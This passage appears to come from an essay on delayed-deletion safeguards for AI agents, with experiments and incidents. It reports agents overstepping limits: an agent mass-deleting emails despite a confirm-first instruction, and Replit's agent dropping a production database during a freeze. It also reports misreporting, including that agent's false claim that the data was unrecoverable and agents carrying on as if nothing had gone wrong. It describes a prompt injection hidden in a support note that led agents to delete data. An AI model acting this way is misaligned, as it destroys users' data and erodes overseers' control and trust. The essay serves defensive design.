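Agents retry calls that time out, so a repeated request should return the original identifier and purge time without creating a second deletion or restarting the delay. The tool should also report "scheduled", not "deleted", so that the agent doesn't tell its user that the data is already gone.

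Error messages need the same care. Prisma, which makes database tools, describes an agent that received a request to change one field and ended up dropping 87 tables. The settings file pointed to the production database, and the tool's warnings named the options that would bypass them. A better message would be:

> The wait on this database is intentional, and retrying will not shorten it. Access is already blocked. The purge is due on 10 March at 09:00. You can release the name now, cancel the deletion, or ask a person for an earlier purge.

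For example, a developer asks an agent on 3 March to rebuild a test database called orders-staging. The agent schedules the old database for deletion. The tool returns a purge time seven days away, along with the database's last use, which was by a program called month-end-test on 1 March. The agent then tries to create the new database but can't, because the old one still has that name.

The error message includes an option to release the name. The agent selects it, and the service renames the old database to orders-staging-del-481 without changing its purge time. The agent creates the new database under the original name less than a minute after the error.

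The next day, the owner sees month-end-test mentioned in the notice and remembers that the old database contains hand-written test cases. The owner cancels the deletion, restores the database under its new name and copies the test cases. An immediate purge would have freed the name just as quickly but destroyed the test cases.

### When agents delete more than people can check

That owner read the notice, but people won't necessarily read more notices if the window is longer. For example, agents might schedule 200 deletions a day when people can check only 20.

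| Window | Deletions pending | Checks people can make in that time | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 7 days | 1,400 | 140 | 10% |
| 30 days | 6,000 | 600 | 10% |

If people can check only *c* of the *d* deletions made each day, the share checked is *c*/*d*, however long the window is. A longer window still gives people more time to notice that something has broken. But if the company refuses to purge anything unchecked, the backlog grows by *d* − *c* a day. At 180 a day, it reaches 5,400 after a month.

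The company can review a larger share of the 200 deletions by grouping them. If five clean-up jobs account for 150 of them, a reviewer can check those five jobs and 15 of the other 50 deletions. Those 20 checks cover 165 deletions, or about 83%. A reviewer could still miss a production database in a group of temporary files, so the system should flag any item that is unusually large, recently used, or not created by the job that is trying to delete it.

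Ranking deletions by consequence helps when a few matter far more than the rest. Suppose an agent requests 200 deletions, ten of databases worth $50,000 each and 190 of files worth $100 each, and reviewers can check only 20. Checking 20 at random would cover about 10% of the total value on average, while checking the 20 most valuable would cover 97%. The ranking may be wrong, so reviewers should use a few of their checks on random items from the bottom of the list.

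A limit on bulk deletion can prevent one bad run from filling the queue. For instance, an agent might be allowed to schedule ten deletions a day of items it didn't create. Any other items would stay in normal use until a person agrees to delete them. The limit should apply to the person or team the agent works for, because an agent may be able to start other agents. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a clean-up command that stayed inside its permitted folder but tried to delete too many files. The paper's system, also called Cordon, held the deletions back, found that they exceeded its limit, and discarded them.

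Notices must reach people through a channel the agent doesn't control. In February 2026 a safety director at Meta's superintelligence laboratory told the agent OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her emails in bulk. "I couldn't stop it from my phone", she wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2026). She had to run to her computer. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), she believed the agent had lost her instruction when it summarised their conversation to save space. A cancel button should therefore go directly to the storage service, cancel all of that agent's pending deletions at once and stop the agent from scheduling more.

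The agent's own account isn't a dependable notice either. Kaya and colleagues found no usable account of the damage in at least 20% of the trials in which agents caused it, usually because the agent had reached its step limit before reporting.

A second agent can also hide a pending deletion from the owner. If an application fails because its database is pending deletion, an agent asked to fix the error might create an empty database with the same name. The application would run again and the alerts would stop, but the original data would still be purged when the delay ended. The system should notify the owner whenever a person or agent replaces a resource that is awaiting deletion.

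After a person cancels a deletion, the agent may schedule it again because its task still includes cleaning up. The tool should report the cancellation to the agent and refuse new requests to delete that resource until a person allows it.

### What current tools restrict

According to Railway's documentation, the command for deleting a single file from a volume won't run when an AI agent invokes it, so a person has to run it. On the same page, Railway describes no such restriction for deleting a whole volume, and lists an option to skip the confirmation. The difference may be deliberate, since a deleted volume has a 48-hour recovery window and the page describes none for a deleted file.

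Railway doesn't explain on that page how the command recognises an agent. A program can look for signs such as settings left by the agent's software, but a script written by the agent might run without them. The agent could also upload an empty file over the original with an overwrite option, and the page mentions no restriction on that option. Detection can stop an agent that uses the command directly, but it can't guarantee that the file is safe.

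According to Abdelwahab, Railway's built-in agent stages every destructive operation, which means it prepares the change and waits for the user to review it. He sums up the company's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Railway also offers outside agents a fixed set of tools with short-lived tokens. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong database, so Abdelwahab's claim that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

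Those tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside services. MCP lets a tool's provider label it as read-only or destructive. Software that runs an agent can approve read-only tools automatically and ask the user about destructive ones. Under MCP, a tool with no labels counts as possibly destructive.

Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that these labels are only hints, and that many providers leave them out. A dishonest provider can label a tool read-only even though it deletes files. The labels "aren't enforcement", so a company that needs a guarantee has to restrict what the tool can access.

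Even accurate MCP labels have no place for a purge date, so a tool that schedules a purge in 30 days and one that purges immediately could both be labeled "destructive". *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes that also cover whether someone can undo an action, who can do it and for how long. The paper's ratings of 481 tools differed from those implied by MCP's labels in 118 cases. This comparison doesn't show which ratings are right. The paper's ratings are drafts made with AI help, and a reviewer's ratings, mostly suggested by AI, matched them for only about half of a sample.

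### Experiments with staging and undo

There is still little research on undoing agents' actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, found that only 27 of 435 works described any way to roll back a change. Even fewer described how to reverse an effect outside the agent's own memory, such as a deletion.

The database experiment by Kaya and colleagues supports making recovery the default. They ran the same agents on nine database systems, mostly with factory settings. Cassandra automatically saves a snapshot before anyone empties or drops a table, and agents caused no permanent loss of protected data in 432 trials. On MySQL and SQLite, agents caused permanent loss in 15% of trials. The loss rate varied about as much between models, from 3.0% to 16.8%.

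The gap between databases is less serious than it appears, because in more than half of the trials with a loss, the agent had destroyed only a spare copy of one table. The researchers had also cleared MySQL's log of changes before each trial, which might have saved some of the data on a real server. They tested Cassandra's recovery seconds after each mistake, so the result doesn't show how long to keep a snapshot.

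*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) begins with 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of the reports that recorded how the agent reacted to the harm, 68% described it carrying on as if nothing had gone wrong. Of those that recorded whether the user could recover, 40% involved a permanent loss, either partial or total.

The researchers then built YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The agent can undo its own changes but can't make them final. The researchers gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a formatting program also deleted documentation. After each command, YoloFS showed the agent which files had changed.

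With that information, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three it accepted the changes, once because it mistook the deletion of the source code for a normal part of publishing a program. The user could still reject those changes. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so damage would be harder to spot in a real project. But the result is a good reason for a deletion tool to return the resource's last use and dependants, since some agents will cancel their own mistakes when they see them.

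Cordon also stages changes, but it checks a whole task before making any of them final. Chen and colleagues tested it on 45 tasks that led an agent into a harmful action. An unprotected agent completed the harmful action in all 45, adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. The tasks were built around the kinds of risk Cordon is meant to catch, so it would probably miss some harmful actions in ordinary use. It also can't protect against operations that bypass it.

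Undoing an action later can destroy other people's work. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a saved copy of a file also erased edits someone had made after the agent's change. Cancelling a pending deletion is usually simpler, because nobody can edit the data while it is hidden. The method for reversing the deletion is also known before the agent acts. *POLAR* (2026) criticises two earlier undo systems, SagaLLM and STRATUS, because people can inspect their recovery steps only after the action.

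The agent's record of events must match the restored data. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that returns both the agent's context and its working environment to an earlier point and keeps a note of what went wrong. Without that note, the agent could repeat the mistake.

### Two lost databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. The agent deleted the production database, which held records of 1,206 executives and nearly as many companies. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's business community, the agent did this during a freeze on changes and after eleven warnings in capital letters. It then said nobody could restore the data.

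That was false. Lemkin was able to recover the data, Fortune (2025) reports, and Kaya and colleagues write that Replit's rollback restored it. A pending-deletion window would therefore have made little difference to whether the data survived. A notice from Replit with the deadline and a restore button would have helped more, because Lemkin wouldn't have had to rely on the agent's answer.

A window also wouldn't have enforced the freeze or kept the application running. Replit addressed the cause by separating the test and production databases, which had been one database.

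Replit now turns on point-in-time recovery for production databases by default, with seven days of history. The feature can also recover emptied tables. Customers can choose a period from six hours to 28 days, depending on their plan, or turn the feature off. They can inspect the database as it was at any second before restoring it. It's important to do this first because after a restore they can go further back but not forward again.

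The second loss happened in 2026, when Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to AWS. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (alexeyondata), he describes how the agent ran a Terraform command that wiped the systems behind DataTalks.Club, his site for online courses. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop, so the software could not tell the real systems from duplicates that were safe to delete.

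The command also deleted the database's automatic snapshots. According to Kaya and colleagues, AWS support restored the data a day later from a snapshot that only it could access. The course site stopped working immediately, so a window of even a few days would probably have let Grigorev cancel the deletion without AWS's help, provided the window covered the snapshots and Terraform couldn't skip it.

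### What waiting costs an agent

A pending-deletion window lets an agent schedule a deletion and carry on with its work. So if developers object that delays take away the speed that makes agents useful, they have a good argument against asking a person to approve every step but a weaker one against the window.

On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS reduced how often Claude Code needed a person's help from 0.9 to 0.4 times per task. Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. The agent didn't have to ask before changing files in its own project because the user could reverse those changes later. By comparison, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless agent runs under a policy that required asking about risky actions, which would have produced 1,904 requests, or about 1.6 per run.

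Cordon slowed tasks more. When a person approved every risky step, the average task took 31.35 seconds instead of 25.55, an increase of about 23%. When Cordon rejected the risky steps instead, tasks took 7.5% less time because many ended early. On two sets of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

None of these experiments involved a wait of several days, or an agent that needed the purge itself to free up storage space or quota. An expedited path can cover many such cases. The agent makes the same call as usual and can't choose the length of the wait. The storage system sets the wait to one hour if, according to its own records, the agent created the resource that day and nothing else has used it.

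Too much friction can also lead people to turn off the protection. Zhong and colleagues mention a user of the coding tool Cursor who turned off its delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

### When an agent reports an emergency

An agent that watches logs overnight may be the first to notice an attack, so its warning should get a quick response. But the warning should only start a request for an early purge, because the agent may have misread the logs or an attacker may have written the log entries.

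Kaya and colleagues hid an instruction in a customer-support note that they asked agents to summarise. On four of the databases, the deletions it requested accounted for a third to a little over half of the original data lost, even with limited permissions. An attacker could just as easily write that a database was leaking and needed an immediate purge. If the word "emergency" shortened the wait, an agent held up by a blocked name would also have a reason to use it.

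*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a tool that agents use to request a return to an earlier state. The tool accepts only a reason and can't change anything itself. A request for an early purge can work the same way. The agent gives its reason and links to the logs, and the system adds the resource's size, owner and last use from its own records. People then decide through the break-glass override, and the purge time stays the same until they do.

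If the data are still in use, the company could let the agent block access for an hour while people investigate. That would stop a leak sooner than waiting for approval, but a false alarm could take a production service offline, so the company should choose in advance which resources an agent may block.

A second AI agent shouldn't count as one of the approvers, since the same planted text could mislead both agents. An agent can also send human approvers the same request fifty times in a minute, so the system should accept only one request per deletion and let only a person reopen a refused request.
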